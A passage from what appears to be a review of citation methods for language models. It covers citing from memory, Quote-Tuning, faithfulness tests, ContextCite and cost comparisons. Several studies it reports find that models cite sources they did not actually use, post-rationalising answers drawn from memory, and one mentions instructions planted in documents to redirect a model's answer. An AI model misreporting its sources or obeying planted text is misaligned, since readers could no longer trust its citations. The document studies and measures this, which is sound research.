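| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

More repetition helped the model memorise which title followed which document but did not help it cite that title in an answer. Khalifa and colleagues had found the same weakness when they put identifiers at the end of documents. Paraphrasing the facts without giving the model practice in using the titles also worked less well than active indexing.

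Citation precision was still rising when the synthetic text reached 16 times the size of the original. But the researchers tested this only on RepliQA, which has 8.9 million tokens, so the largest amount of synthetic text was about 142 million tokens. The result doesn't show that the full collection, let alone a commercial training set, would benefit as much.

The quality of the synthetic text matters too. Llama-3-8B reached 30.6% citation precision on RepliQA when trained on text from GPT-4.1-mini, and 25.3% when trained on a larger amount of text from a 3-billion-parameter model. One published training example dates the television western *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s, although it ran from 1971 to 1973. A model trained on it would learn a false fact together with a real title.

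### Using memory when search is poor

A model that can cite from memory has something to fall back on when a search returns the wrong documents. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this on RepliQA by mixing results from a good search method with results from BM25, which did worse in their tests. The *joint* system saw the retrieved documents but could also cite from memory. The *fallback* system answered from the documents and switched to the joint system only if it judged them insufficient. The figures show how often the answers were correct:

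| System | Good search | Poor search (80% BM25) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Search only | 62.2% | 19.8% |
| Joint | 59.2% | 36.1% |
| Fallback | 62.5% | 32.9% |

The researchers report a similar pattern for citations. Memory helped considerably when search was poor but added almost nothing when search was good. The fallback system also had trouble recognising misleading documents. With good search, it correctly answered only 6.0% of the questions that memory alone would have got right and search alone would have got wrong.

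### Training a model to quote from memory

Quote-Tuning, the method in *Verifiable by Design*, teaches a model to repeat text from a trusted collection instead of naming a document. It measures word-for-word overlap with Wikipedia by the QUIP-Score described earlier. The training has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Software looks for a pair of answers with similar lengths but clearly different scores. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.
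3. Preference training makes the model favour the answer that quotes more.

The length rule prevents the model from learning to write shorter answers. Without it, the average answer on Natural Questions fell from 116 to 106 tokens.

In the table, ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference answer and stands in for adequacy. Perplexity stands in for fluency, and lower is better:

| Task | Version | QUIP-Score | ROUGE-L | Perplexity |
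|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.9% | 22.4 | 4.96 |
| Natural Questions | Best of 32 answers by QUIP-Score | 50.4% | 23.3 | 4.40 |
| Natural Questions | Quote-Tuning | 54.5% | 24.2 | 3.78 |
| ELI5 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.8% | 18.8 | 3.93 |
| ELI5 | Quote-Tuning on Natural Questions | 41.4% | 18.3 | 3.55 |
| Completing Wikipedia passages | Llama-2-7B | 25.7% | 21.8 | 9.03 |
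| Completing Wikipedia passages | Quote-Tuning | 59.2% | 23.1 | 5.39 |

The paper's largest relative gain was 130%, on the last task, compared with 56% on Natural Questions. Adequacy stayed about the same. The improvement in fluency is harder to interpret because a model that has memorised Wikipedia can easily predict sentences from it, whether or not they read well in the answer.

When asked who had won the most NBA MVP awards, the original model answered LeBron James, with four, followed by Bill Russell, with five. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, and the answer's QUIP-Score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%. On TruthfulQA, the combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

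The method also worked on models released in 2024, a year after Llama 2. It raised the QUIP-Score on Natural Questions from 33.0% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.0% to 44.9% for Gemma-2-9B.

The score doesn't distinguish one long quotation from many short fragments, and the model doesn't name the article it is quoting. Separate software could find the article. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights parts of an answer that occur word for word in a model's training data and shows the matching documents. The tool takes an average of 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens, but it needs access to the full training data, which many developers keep private.

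### Why a remembered title is weaker evidence

When a model cites a remembered title instead of a retrieved passage, the reader has to search the whole document for the supporting text. The arXiv papers in Cite Pretrain average about 5,000 tokens. The system also has to fetch the document before it can check the claim against it. Looking up a document by title is simple, but the system needs a stored copy of the collection and a reliable way to judge whether the document supports the claim, as in post-hoc attribution.

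Restricting the model to real titles prevents invented references, but it also makes bad citations harder to notice. Readers can catch an invented paper by searching for it, but a real title looks trustworthy even if the document is irrelevant. For example, the model trained with active indexing correctly explained why online communities decline as they grow, but none of its citations supported the answer, including a document on the far right in Canada that it cited for several claims.

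Some correct citations may also be guesses based on titles. Wikipedia articles are usually named after their subjects, which helps to explain the 20.0% precision on ASQA before any indexing. In an experiment on RepliQA alone, active indexing had a precision of 55.9% when the right title was close in meaning to the question and answer, and 40.0% when many other titles were closer. The model had therefore learned real links between facts and documents, but an obvious title still helped. Titles could also mislead the model. For a claim about internet access in Boston, it cited a document on "smart city infrastructure" instead of the one on Boston's infrastructure plans.

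Khalifa and colleagues argue that citing from memory is more faithful than retrieval because the same model supplies the answer and the source. Their experiment supports this better than real text could, because each of its facts belongs to only one document. Most real facts appear in many documents, and the model may have learned a fact long before anyone added titles to its training text. Retrieval doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) found that a model can answer from memory and then pick a passage that agrees.

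### Adding documents and scaling up

Training Qwen2.5-7B took 43 hours of computing on an Nvidia H200 chip with passive indexing and up to 320 hours with active indexing, not counting synthetic text generation. Answering a question then takes less computing than with ordinary retrieval, which needs about 130 times as many input tokens.

To add a document to a search system, a developer only has to index it. With active indexing, the developer has to generate new questions and answers, train the model again, and check that it hasn't forgotten older material. Training on a narrow set of documents can make a model considerably worse on other material. After active indexing on RepliQA alone, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.7 to 26.5, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56.0% to 50.5%, even after fine-tuning for that task. Training on the same documents without titles had similar effects (perplexity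 of 32.2 and accuracy of 50.8%), so the main cause was the narrow material. A developer could mix in older text to reduce forgetting, but each update would then take more compute.

The largest model in these citation experiments had 14 billion parameters. A collection of one trillion tokens would be about 2,500 times the size of Cite Pretrain's, and active indexing at the same rate would add another seven trillion tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia, which would require less computation. The other two groups warn that a model trained to reveal its sources could expose private or copyrighted text, and this restriction would reduce that risk too.

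## Whether the cited source is where the claim came from

A language model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany without reading anything. If a document in its prompt states this, the model can cite that document, and the citation will pass any test of whether the source supports the claim. The output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or remembered it and then found a passage that agreed. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the second process *post-rationalisation*. Systems that look for new sources after finishing the answer always work roughly this way, but a model that cites as it writes can do it too.

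They call a citation faithful if the document was in the prompt, supports the claim and causally influenced it. A citation can therefore support a claim without being faithful. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the search for supporting text *corroborative* attribution and the search for whatever led the model to its claim *contributive* attribution.

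A single answer doesn't show where its claims came from, so researchers change the prompt and compare the answers. According to Wallat and colleagues, if a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the prompt should not change the citation, and altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the claim or make the model rely on something else.

### Planting the model's own words

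Wallat and colleagues tested the first condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a phrase, usually two to four tokens long, that the model had given a citation for, and added it to a passage the model had not cited for that phrase. The model then answered again with the altered passage in the prompt.

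The model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 55% if it had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% if the passage was relevant but previously uncited. The paper's abstract presents the 57% as the share of citations that are unfaithful. That goes too far, because the researchers altered these passages to attract citations, so the test can't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

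In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

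Khan and Bhuyan also added a control without the planted words, which matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation to such a passage counts, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them, so planting does not explain the high rate. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer. Planting moved the citation to these passages for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages.

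These results show that a model may choose a citation by matching words, but they don't show that it answered from memory. In the Joker example, it could have read the answer in the Ledger article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Experiments on a model's internal computations also point to matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones made the model add a citation. Citation depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The values at the answer, such as Kampala, were not among the strongest influences. The decision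 to cite may therefore be partly separate from working out the answer, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer.

### Changing a value in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested the second condition. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They then used software to replace it with a false number throughout the passages, and had the model answer again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original. The researchers discarded cases where it gave neither.

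For example, researchers changed the date of the first iPhone in the passages to 1967, and Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is false but faithful to the passages. When they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, the model still answered 1977 and cited three passages, none of which now contained that year.

On ASQA, the share of claims from memory among the Qwen2.5 models tested ranged from 1.2% for the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). It was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the model family matters as well as the size. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for their other claims. All six models tested date from 2024, and none was a frontier model.

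The first version of this test gave much higher rates because the software changed the text of a passage but not its title. A passage called "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in the text, and a model that read 2016 in the title would count as answering from memory. The researchers discovered the problem when people checked 97 cases without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of the labels, 15 of them because of this fault. The corrected test changes titles too and leaves out any case where the value appears in the question:

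| Model | Dataset | From memory, first version | From memory, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |

Abbas and colleagues at first thought the similar rates across datasets showed that the finding was stable, but the fault had caused the similarity. Running the same software on more data would not have exposed the fault. Passages can also reveal a value indirectly. For example, a reader who knows when George Harrison was born and how old he was when his album came out can work out the album's year, even if someone has changed that year in the text.

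The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share from memory was 4.6% when they moved it by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at the usual 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The rates therefore partly measure how readily a model rejects an implausible date, which is often good judgement. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false date with a note that it looked wrong. These cases count as using the passages, and without them its rate would be 20.0%.

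A more fundamental limitation is that the test only shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages disagree. In the original prompt they agreed, and either might have been enough to produce the answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the changed passages in 191 of those cases.

The researchers also used four entailment models to try to detect claims made from memory, but the models did little or no better than chance. The researchers argue that any check for support must fail here because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This argument is sound for ordinary citations, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the changed passages contradicted the remembered values and a good checker should have detected that. The result is better evidence that entailment models fail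 to detect changed dates.

### Removing sentences at random

Both tests show whether a model's behaviour depends on its sources, but neither identifies the sentences behind a particular claim. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with *context ablation*, which means removing part of the input to see what changes. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the documents in the prompt into sentences.
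2. Remove a random selection of sentences and compute the probability that the model would still write the same claim. Repeat this at least 32 times.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from the sentences that remain.
4. Use the weights in the formula as scores for the sentences.

For *d* sentences, the formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

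Here *p* is the probability of the claim, *b* is a constant, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is kept and 0 if it is removed. The left side, called the logit, is more suitable than a probability for adding up separate effects because it can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a model reads these four sentences:

- A: Work on the Brooklyn Bridge began in 1870.
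- B: Washington Roebling fell ill in 1872.
- C: His wife Emily carried his instructions to the engineers.
- D: The Manhattan Bridge opened in 1909.

It then writes that Roebling fell ill about two years after work on the Brooklyn Bridge began. Eight trials might give these results, with invented probabilities:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the claim | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −3.89 |
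| A, D | 0.12 | −1.99 |
| B, D | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| A, B | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| C, D | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| A, C | 0.12 | −1.99 |
| B, C | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.75 | 1.10 |

This selection is balanced, unlike most random ones, so the best weight for a sentence is the average logit with it minus the average without it. For A, that is −0.47 − (−2.43) = 1.96. The weights for B, C and D are 2.98, 0.09 and −0.04. A and B therefore led to the claim, while C and D made almost no difference. ContextCite fits the formula with LASSO, a method that favours small weights, so it would reduce the weights for A and B slightly and probably set the other two to zero.

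Four sentences are few enough to remove one at a time, but the method saves work on long documents. In one of the researchers' examples, 32 trials were enough to find which two of the 98 sentences mattered for an answer about Antarctica.

A sentence can score highly without supporting the claim. If the model had written that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1909, sentence D would probably have scored highest, and the reader could have seen where the mistake came from.

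ContextCite is less useful for detecting answers from memory. When Abbas and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, it did no better than chance at telling these answers from the others. If several passages contain the same value, removing one hardly changes the claim's probability, wherever the claim came from. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without all the passages worked better, but at best 45% of the claims this method flagged had come from memory.

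### When faithfulness matters

Suppose a health agency lowers the recommended dose of a drug on its website. A model that takes the dose from the page will give the new one, but a model that learned the old dose in training may keep giving it and cite the corrected page, much as Qwen2.5-7B did with *Smokey and the Bandit*. Checking whether the page supported the answer would not have revealed this problem before the correction, because the page still listed the old dose.

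Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are hard to understand and a reader may be unable to judge whether they support a claim. Such a reader is likely to assume from the citation that the model worked from the document. Developers also need to know what influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to make a model give a different answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

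A reader who only wants to verify a claim has less reason to care whether it came from the cited source. A passage that establishes a date does so however the model found it, just as a historian may remember a date and then look up a reference. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage does nothing to confirm a claim that it agrees with but didn't produce. This seems too strong, because the passage is evidence about the date, not about the model. Their concern is more convincing when sources disagree, since a model that starts from its own answer may cite the one passage that agrees and ignore the rest. Even in the drug example, a reader who opened the corrected page would see that it no longer supports the answer, so the danger is greater for people who trust a citation without opening it.

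### Training for faithfulness as well as support

Most studies of citation training measure only whether the cited source supports the claim. In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues used context ablation as a training reward, but the main gain they report is in citation F1, which also measures support.

Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct answers. None was significantly more faithful than the original model on any of the four datasets, and one, R-Search, was 3 percentage points worse on one of them. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. But the agents had to answer from fixed passages even though they had been trained to search, and none had been rewarded for citing faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting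 test to the reward but haven't tried it.

The most direct evidence that training can help comes from *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). Zhou, Sang and colleagues had a model end each answer with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". To find the correct label, they removed that information and had the model answer four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the information, and as not influential if the model still gave that answer at least three times. They then trained the model on its own answers with the last line corrected.

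The models' score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often a model names information that mattered and how often it leaves out information that didn't. Guessing gives 0.50. For suggestions from a user, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86. Eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. Qwen3-8B's score also rose on science questions with passages that argued for a wrong answer, from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84, although it had not trained on such passages. Before training, it often credited a passage that had made no difference.

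Zhou and colleagues used questions with short answers and didn't measure whether the named source supported the answer. Reporting what the model relied on can also conflict with citing a source that supports the answer. Under their rule, a model given a document that names Berlin as the capital should report that it relied on nothing if it would have answered "Berlin" without the document. That report would be honest, but a reader who wanted to check the answer would lose a useful citation.

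## How the methods compare, and what they cost

Researchers rarely test citation methods in the same way. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics and 231 datasets in 134 papers, so scores from different papers often can't be compared. In one of the few direct comparisons, Saxena and colleagues tested citing while writing against citing afterwards.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

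They tested four methods of each kind, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all but one. The questions came from ALCE and from LongBench-Cite, which has long documents. The other two datasets were FEVER, which has claims, and REASONS, which has sentences from scientific papers that need a citation.

Two of the methods allow a fairly close comparison because they use the same retrieval software and differ mainly in when the model cites. The "advanced" methods differ in more ways. The one that cites while writing is the chain-of-thought procedure of Ji and colleagues. The one that cites afterwards, called CEG, searches for evidence, attaches citations and verifies them in repeated rounds. Each cell gives citation correctness and gold-citation coverage in per cent, then seconds per answer. Correctness here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against the dataset's reference citations:

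| Dataset | Method | Citing while writing | Citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Plain retrieval | 31.9 / 34.0 / 6.5 | 34.0 / 62.0 / 9.1 |
| ALCE | Advanced | 20.5 / 37.2 / 17.2 | 42.2 / 74.8 / 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | Plain retrieval | 16.7 / 57.7 / 5.5 | 9.3 / 78.0 / 5.8 |
| LongBench-Cite | Advanced | 12.1 / 65.2 / 17.5 | 11.5 / 78.2 / 9.7 |
| REASONS | Plain retrieval | 28.2 / 80.2 / 4.1 | 27.2 / 81.4 / 10.1 |
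| REASONS | Advanced | 27.2 / 97.0 / 9.6 | 25.9 / 98.9 / 6.6 |
| FEVER | Plain retrieval | 76.9 / 70.2 / 3.0 | 67.1 / 75.4 / 2.8 |
| FEVER | Advanced | 93.7 / 27.2 / 3.4 | 76.6 / 74.4 / 2.4 |

Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after writing as the default for high-stakes work, and citing while writing for strict claim verification. The results of the advanced methods on ALCE and FEVER fit this advice best. With plain retrieval, adding citations afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets, but it was more correct only on ALCE, by 2 points.

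Whether a model used retrieval mattered more than when it added citations. Retrieval raised correctness by 5 to 50 points over prompting alone in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, on ALCE, a prompt to answer and then add citations scored 88.1% without retrieval and 34.0% with it. The paper doesn't explain this, but the version without retrieval had a precision of exactly 100%, which suggests a fault in how the researchers adapted or scored the dataset. LongCite's trained model was less correct than plain retrieval on ALCE (25.3%), but took about half as long.

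The coverage scores are also hard to interpret. The paper defines recall as the share of reference citations that a method retrieves and coverage as the share present in its response, so the two should be nearly equal. But on REASONS, prompting the model to cite while writing gave 2.0% recall and 95.4% coverage. On FEVER, the advanced method that cites while writing gave 88.1% recall and 27.2% coverage. One of the paper's charts labels the measure "entailed coverage", so it may depend on an entailment judgement that the definition omits. Until that is clear, the reported trade-off between coverage and correctness is weak evidence for either approach.

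The two approaches also had different tasks on the adapted datasets. On FEVER, a method that cites afterwards receives a finished claim, while one that cites while writing must also write the claim. On REASONS, the model that cites while writing chooses from a limited list of titles and rewrites the sentence.

Two annotators from a university library checked 100 outputs for each method and dataset. They found every claim supported in 78% of outputs with citations added afterwards and in 69% of the other outputs. Citations that were invented or outside the reference collection appeared in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. Citing afterwards did better on average on both measures, but the averages combine methods of very different quality, and not every method was tested on every dataset.

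### Why ALCE's result points the other way

In ALCE's experiments, matching passages to finished answers gave much worse citations than citing while writing, probably because ChatGPT had written those answers from memory.

Gao and colleagues applied the same matching step to FiD, a small question-answering model that reads five retrieved passages before it answers. Recall was 58.1% on ASQA and 39.3% on ELI5, compared with 26.7% and 15.5% for ChatGPT's answers from memory. FiD is a different model, and the researchers had trained it on ASQA, so drafting from retrieved passages may not explain the whole gain. But FiD's answers contained less of the expected content than ChatGPT's (28.4% against 38.3% on ASQA), so better answers can't explain the gain. In the plain-retrieval test by Saxena and colleagues, the model likewise had the retrieved sentences in its prompt.

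A new search can also help. Unlike ALCE's matching step, CEG searches again and checks what it finds. Compared with plain retrieval followed by citation, CEG raised precision on ALCE from 44.1% to 62.6%, though recall rose only from 27.7% to 31.8%.

The task is easier still when the system has only a few relevant documents to choose from. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, software searched such documents for evidence after Gemma had answered. Its F1 score for citing the right documents was 93.7 on ASQA (an average of 1.6 documents per question), 82.5 on ExpertQA (3.3) and 47.4 on BioASQ (5). Gemma's own citations scored 18.2, 42.2 and 36.6. But the sentences the software chose were less similar in meaning to the claims, so finding the right document didn't guarantee good evidence within it.

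The two studies also score citations differently: ALCE accepts any passage that supports the claim, while Saxena and colleagues look for the reference citation. Their advice is therefore too broad. Citing afterwards is reasonable if the draft comes from documents the software can search, or if the software can search again and leave a claim uncited, but it is a poor default for answers the model writes from memory.

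### Right answers with missing citations

A model can answer correctly from its documents but fail to cite all the evidence. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call this *citation failure*, to distinguish it from a wrong answer that no citation could support. In one of their examples, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model gives the correct date but cites only the second document, a reader who doesn't know the capital can't verify the answer.

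They tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, with about 20 documents per question. The table shows citation recall for correct answers only, in per cent. RepliQA needs one document, MuSiQue needs a chain of two to four, and NeoQA needs two news articles:

| Model | RepliQA | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
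| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

Only the smallest models had much trouble when one document was enough. When the answer needed several documents, every model failed to cite some of them. GPT-5.2 answered about 1,660 of the MuSiQue questions correctly but left out at least one necessary document in 504 of those answers, or 30%. It was one citation short on average, and 89% of the citations it gave were right. A reader who checked only those citations would rarely notice a problem.

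Models usually cited the document that contained the words of the answer and left out the documents needed for earlier steps. Search software found some of the documents the models missed because it also compared documents with the question, which often shares words with the first step.

Buchmann and Gurevych therefore combined three signals: the probability the model gave to each citation, its attention to each document while it answered, and the scores from two search methods. They weighted the signals with a simple formula fitted to training examples. On MuSiQue, recall rose from 49.1% to 79.1% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 76.1% to 85.4% for Qwen3-32B. On QASPER, the share of answers with adequate support rose from 46.7% to 73.2% for the Llama model but stayed at about 63% for the Qwen model.

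The gains on MuSiQue partly reflect the number of citations allowed. The combined method always returned one more document than the reference evidence contained, while the models tended to cite too few. In deployment, the right number wouldn't be known, and the researchers did not test how many unnecessary citations the method adds.

The model doesn't have to generate any extra text for this method, but reading the attention values usually takes another pass through the model. Developers who can't see those values could use the search scores and citation probabilities alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, this raised average recall across the four main datasets from 76.9% to 89.8%, compared with 90.9% using all the signals.

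### The methods side by side

Each row below compares a method with a baseline from the same test. The figures are changes in percentage points, except for fluency, which is in points on a 100-point scale. A dash marks a missing comparison. The dataset is ASQA unless the row names another.

| Method and baseline | Citation recall | Citation precision | Answer coverage or correctness | Fluency | Computation |
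|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full citing instruction, against a short one (ChatGPT) | +4.0 | −0.7 | +0.9 | +2.5 | Slightly longer prompt |
| Reasoning steps in the prompt, against none (LLaMA-2-70B) | +5.4 | +9.8 | +3.8 | −3.1 | Longer prompt and output |
| Evidence first with ReClaim, against one prompted pass (Llama 3 8B) | +37.4 | +31.5 | −1.7 | +8.9 | More than twice the output |
| Exact quotation with approximate matching, against a prompt (Qwen3-8B) | — | — | 41.5 points more questions unanswered | — | Up to three retries |
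| Human feedback, against fine-tuning alone (GopherCite, Natural Questions) | — | — | +10.5 for answers both plausible and supported | — | No extra step when answering |
| Synthetic data with AGREE, against a prompt (LLaMA-2-13B) | +12.0 | +15.9 | +0.5 | — | 1,210 tokens per query instead of 2,800 |
| Training with automated rewards, against imitation alone (LLaMA-2-7B) | +3.0 | +8.3 | +4.5 | — | No extra step when answering |
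| Tree search with Think&Cite, against one pass (GPT-4o) | +21.0 | +11.5 | +8.8 | — | Up to 30 rounds of search |
| Answering from memory and citing afterwards, against writing from passages (ChatGPT) | −46.9 | −45.8 | −2.1 | −13.9 | Shorter prompt, one search per statement |
| Citing afterwards with retrieval, against citing while writing (Llama-3.1-8B, all of ALCE) | +2.0 | +1.9 | — | — | 9.1 seconds instead of 6.5 |
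| Best of four, against one answer (ChatGPT) | +11.2 | +9.1 | −0.2 | +10.4 | Four answers, plus checking |
| Revision with OpenScholar, against plain retrieval (GPT-4o, computer science) | +8.4 for recall and precision combined (F1) | See recall | +5.3 | — | About 5 cents instead of 1 |
| Combined citation scores, against the model's citations (Llama-3.3-70B, MuSiQue) | +30.0 | — | Answers unchanged | Answers unchanged | One more pass through the model |
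| Active indexing for citing from memory, against passive indexing (Qwen2.5-7B) | — | +6.8 | +6.1 | — | Up to 320 hours of training instead of 43 |

The size of a gain depends heavily on the model. Best-of-four raised recall on ASQA by 11.2 points for ChatGPT, 20.8 for Vicuna-13B and 30.5 for Oasst-33B. The last two, both open models, cited much worse to begin with. ReClaim's 37.4-point gain therefore doesn't show that it would improve a strong model more than best-of-four would.

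Only the three ChatGPT rows share a model and a test. Among those, best-of-four improved citations most, although the gain was smaller in human ratings than in the automatic score. Its higher fluency may be noise, because Gao and colleagues ran it only once due to the cost, their fluency measure is sensitive to length and style, and fluency fell slightly on ELI5.

Yu and colleagues directly compared two trained methods, C²-Cite and FRONT. C²-Cite cited slightly better, and its score for answer correctness was 17.4% higher in relative terms. No model in the table is from 2026, and newer models may have less room for improvement.

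Better passages can improve an answer with little improvement in its citations. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the five passages that contained the most expected answers, answer coverage rose from 40.4% to 48.9%, but citation recall rose only from 73.6% to 74.5%. Putting more resources into retrieval may therefore address a different problem than putting more into citation.

### Extra tokens for a 300-word answer

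Studies report computation in tokens, seconds, cents or not at all. A worked example puts three common methods in the same unit. It assumes the following:

- Three words take four tokens, so the answer is 400 tokens long. It has 15 sentences.
- The prompt has five passages of 100 words and another 100 words for the instruction and question, or 800 tokens in all.
- A revision starts with 100 tokens of feedback, and the model then rewrites the whole answer. It reads the prompt and the latest draft each time.
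- Each sentence has one quotation of 25 words.
- A token that the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

Citation markers are left out because every version needs them. The last column counts one ordinary answer as 1:

| Method | Extra tokens written | Extra tokens read | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4.0 |
| One revision | 500 | 2,500 | 2.8 |
| Three revisions after one round of feedback | 1,300 | 5,100 | 5.1 |
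| A quotation for every sentence | 500 | 0 | 1.9 |
| The same, after three failed attempts | 3,200 | 2,400 | 7.6 |

For one revision, the model reads 1,200 tokens to write its feedback and 1,300 to rewrite the answer, a total of 2,500. It writes 100 tokens of feedback and 400 of new text.

Best-of-four also needs a judge, which must make 60 judgements to check 15 sentences in each of four answers. If each judgement involves one passage and one sentence, totalling 160 tokens, the judge processes 9,600 tokens. The judge in ALCE has 11 billion parameters, so this can take little compute compared with running a large commercial model, but a lot compared with running a small one.

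The number of added tokens varies most for quotation. FullCite allows quotations of 20 to 512 characters, so 15 of them would add between 75 and 1,920 tokens at four characters per token. If the model writes sentence numbers and software copies the text, each citation might take only four tokens, or 60 for all 15. The row with failed attempts is an upper limit, because software can stop an invalid answer before it is complete.

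The methods rank differently by waiting time. A system can write four answers at once, so the user waits for about 400 tokens plus the checks. With one revision or quotations, the model has to write 900 tokens in sequence. Models that reason before they answer would take longer in every case, and each new attempt could repeat the reasoning.

If long documents brought the prompt to 50,000 tokens, quotations would add only about 5% to the cost of an answer, but one revision would still roughly triple it and best-of-four would quadruple it. If the software could process the documents once and reuse the result for all four answers, best-of-four would add only about 12%, not counting the judge.
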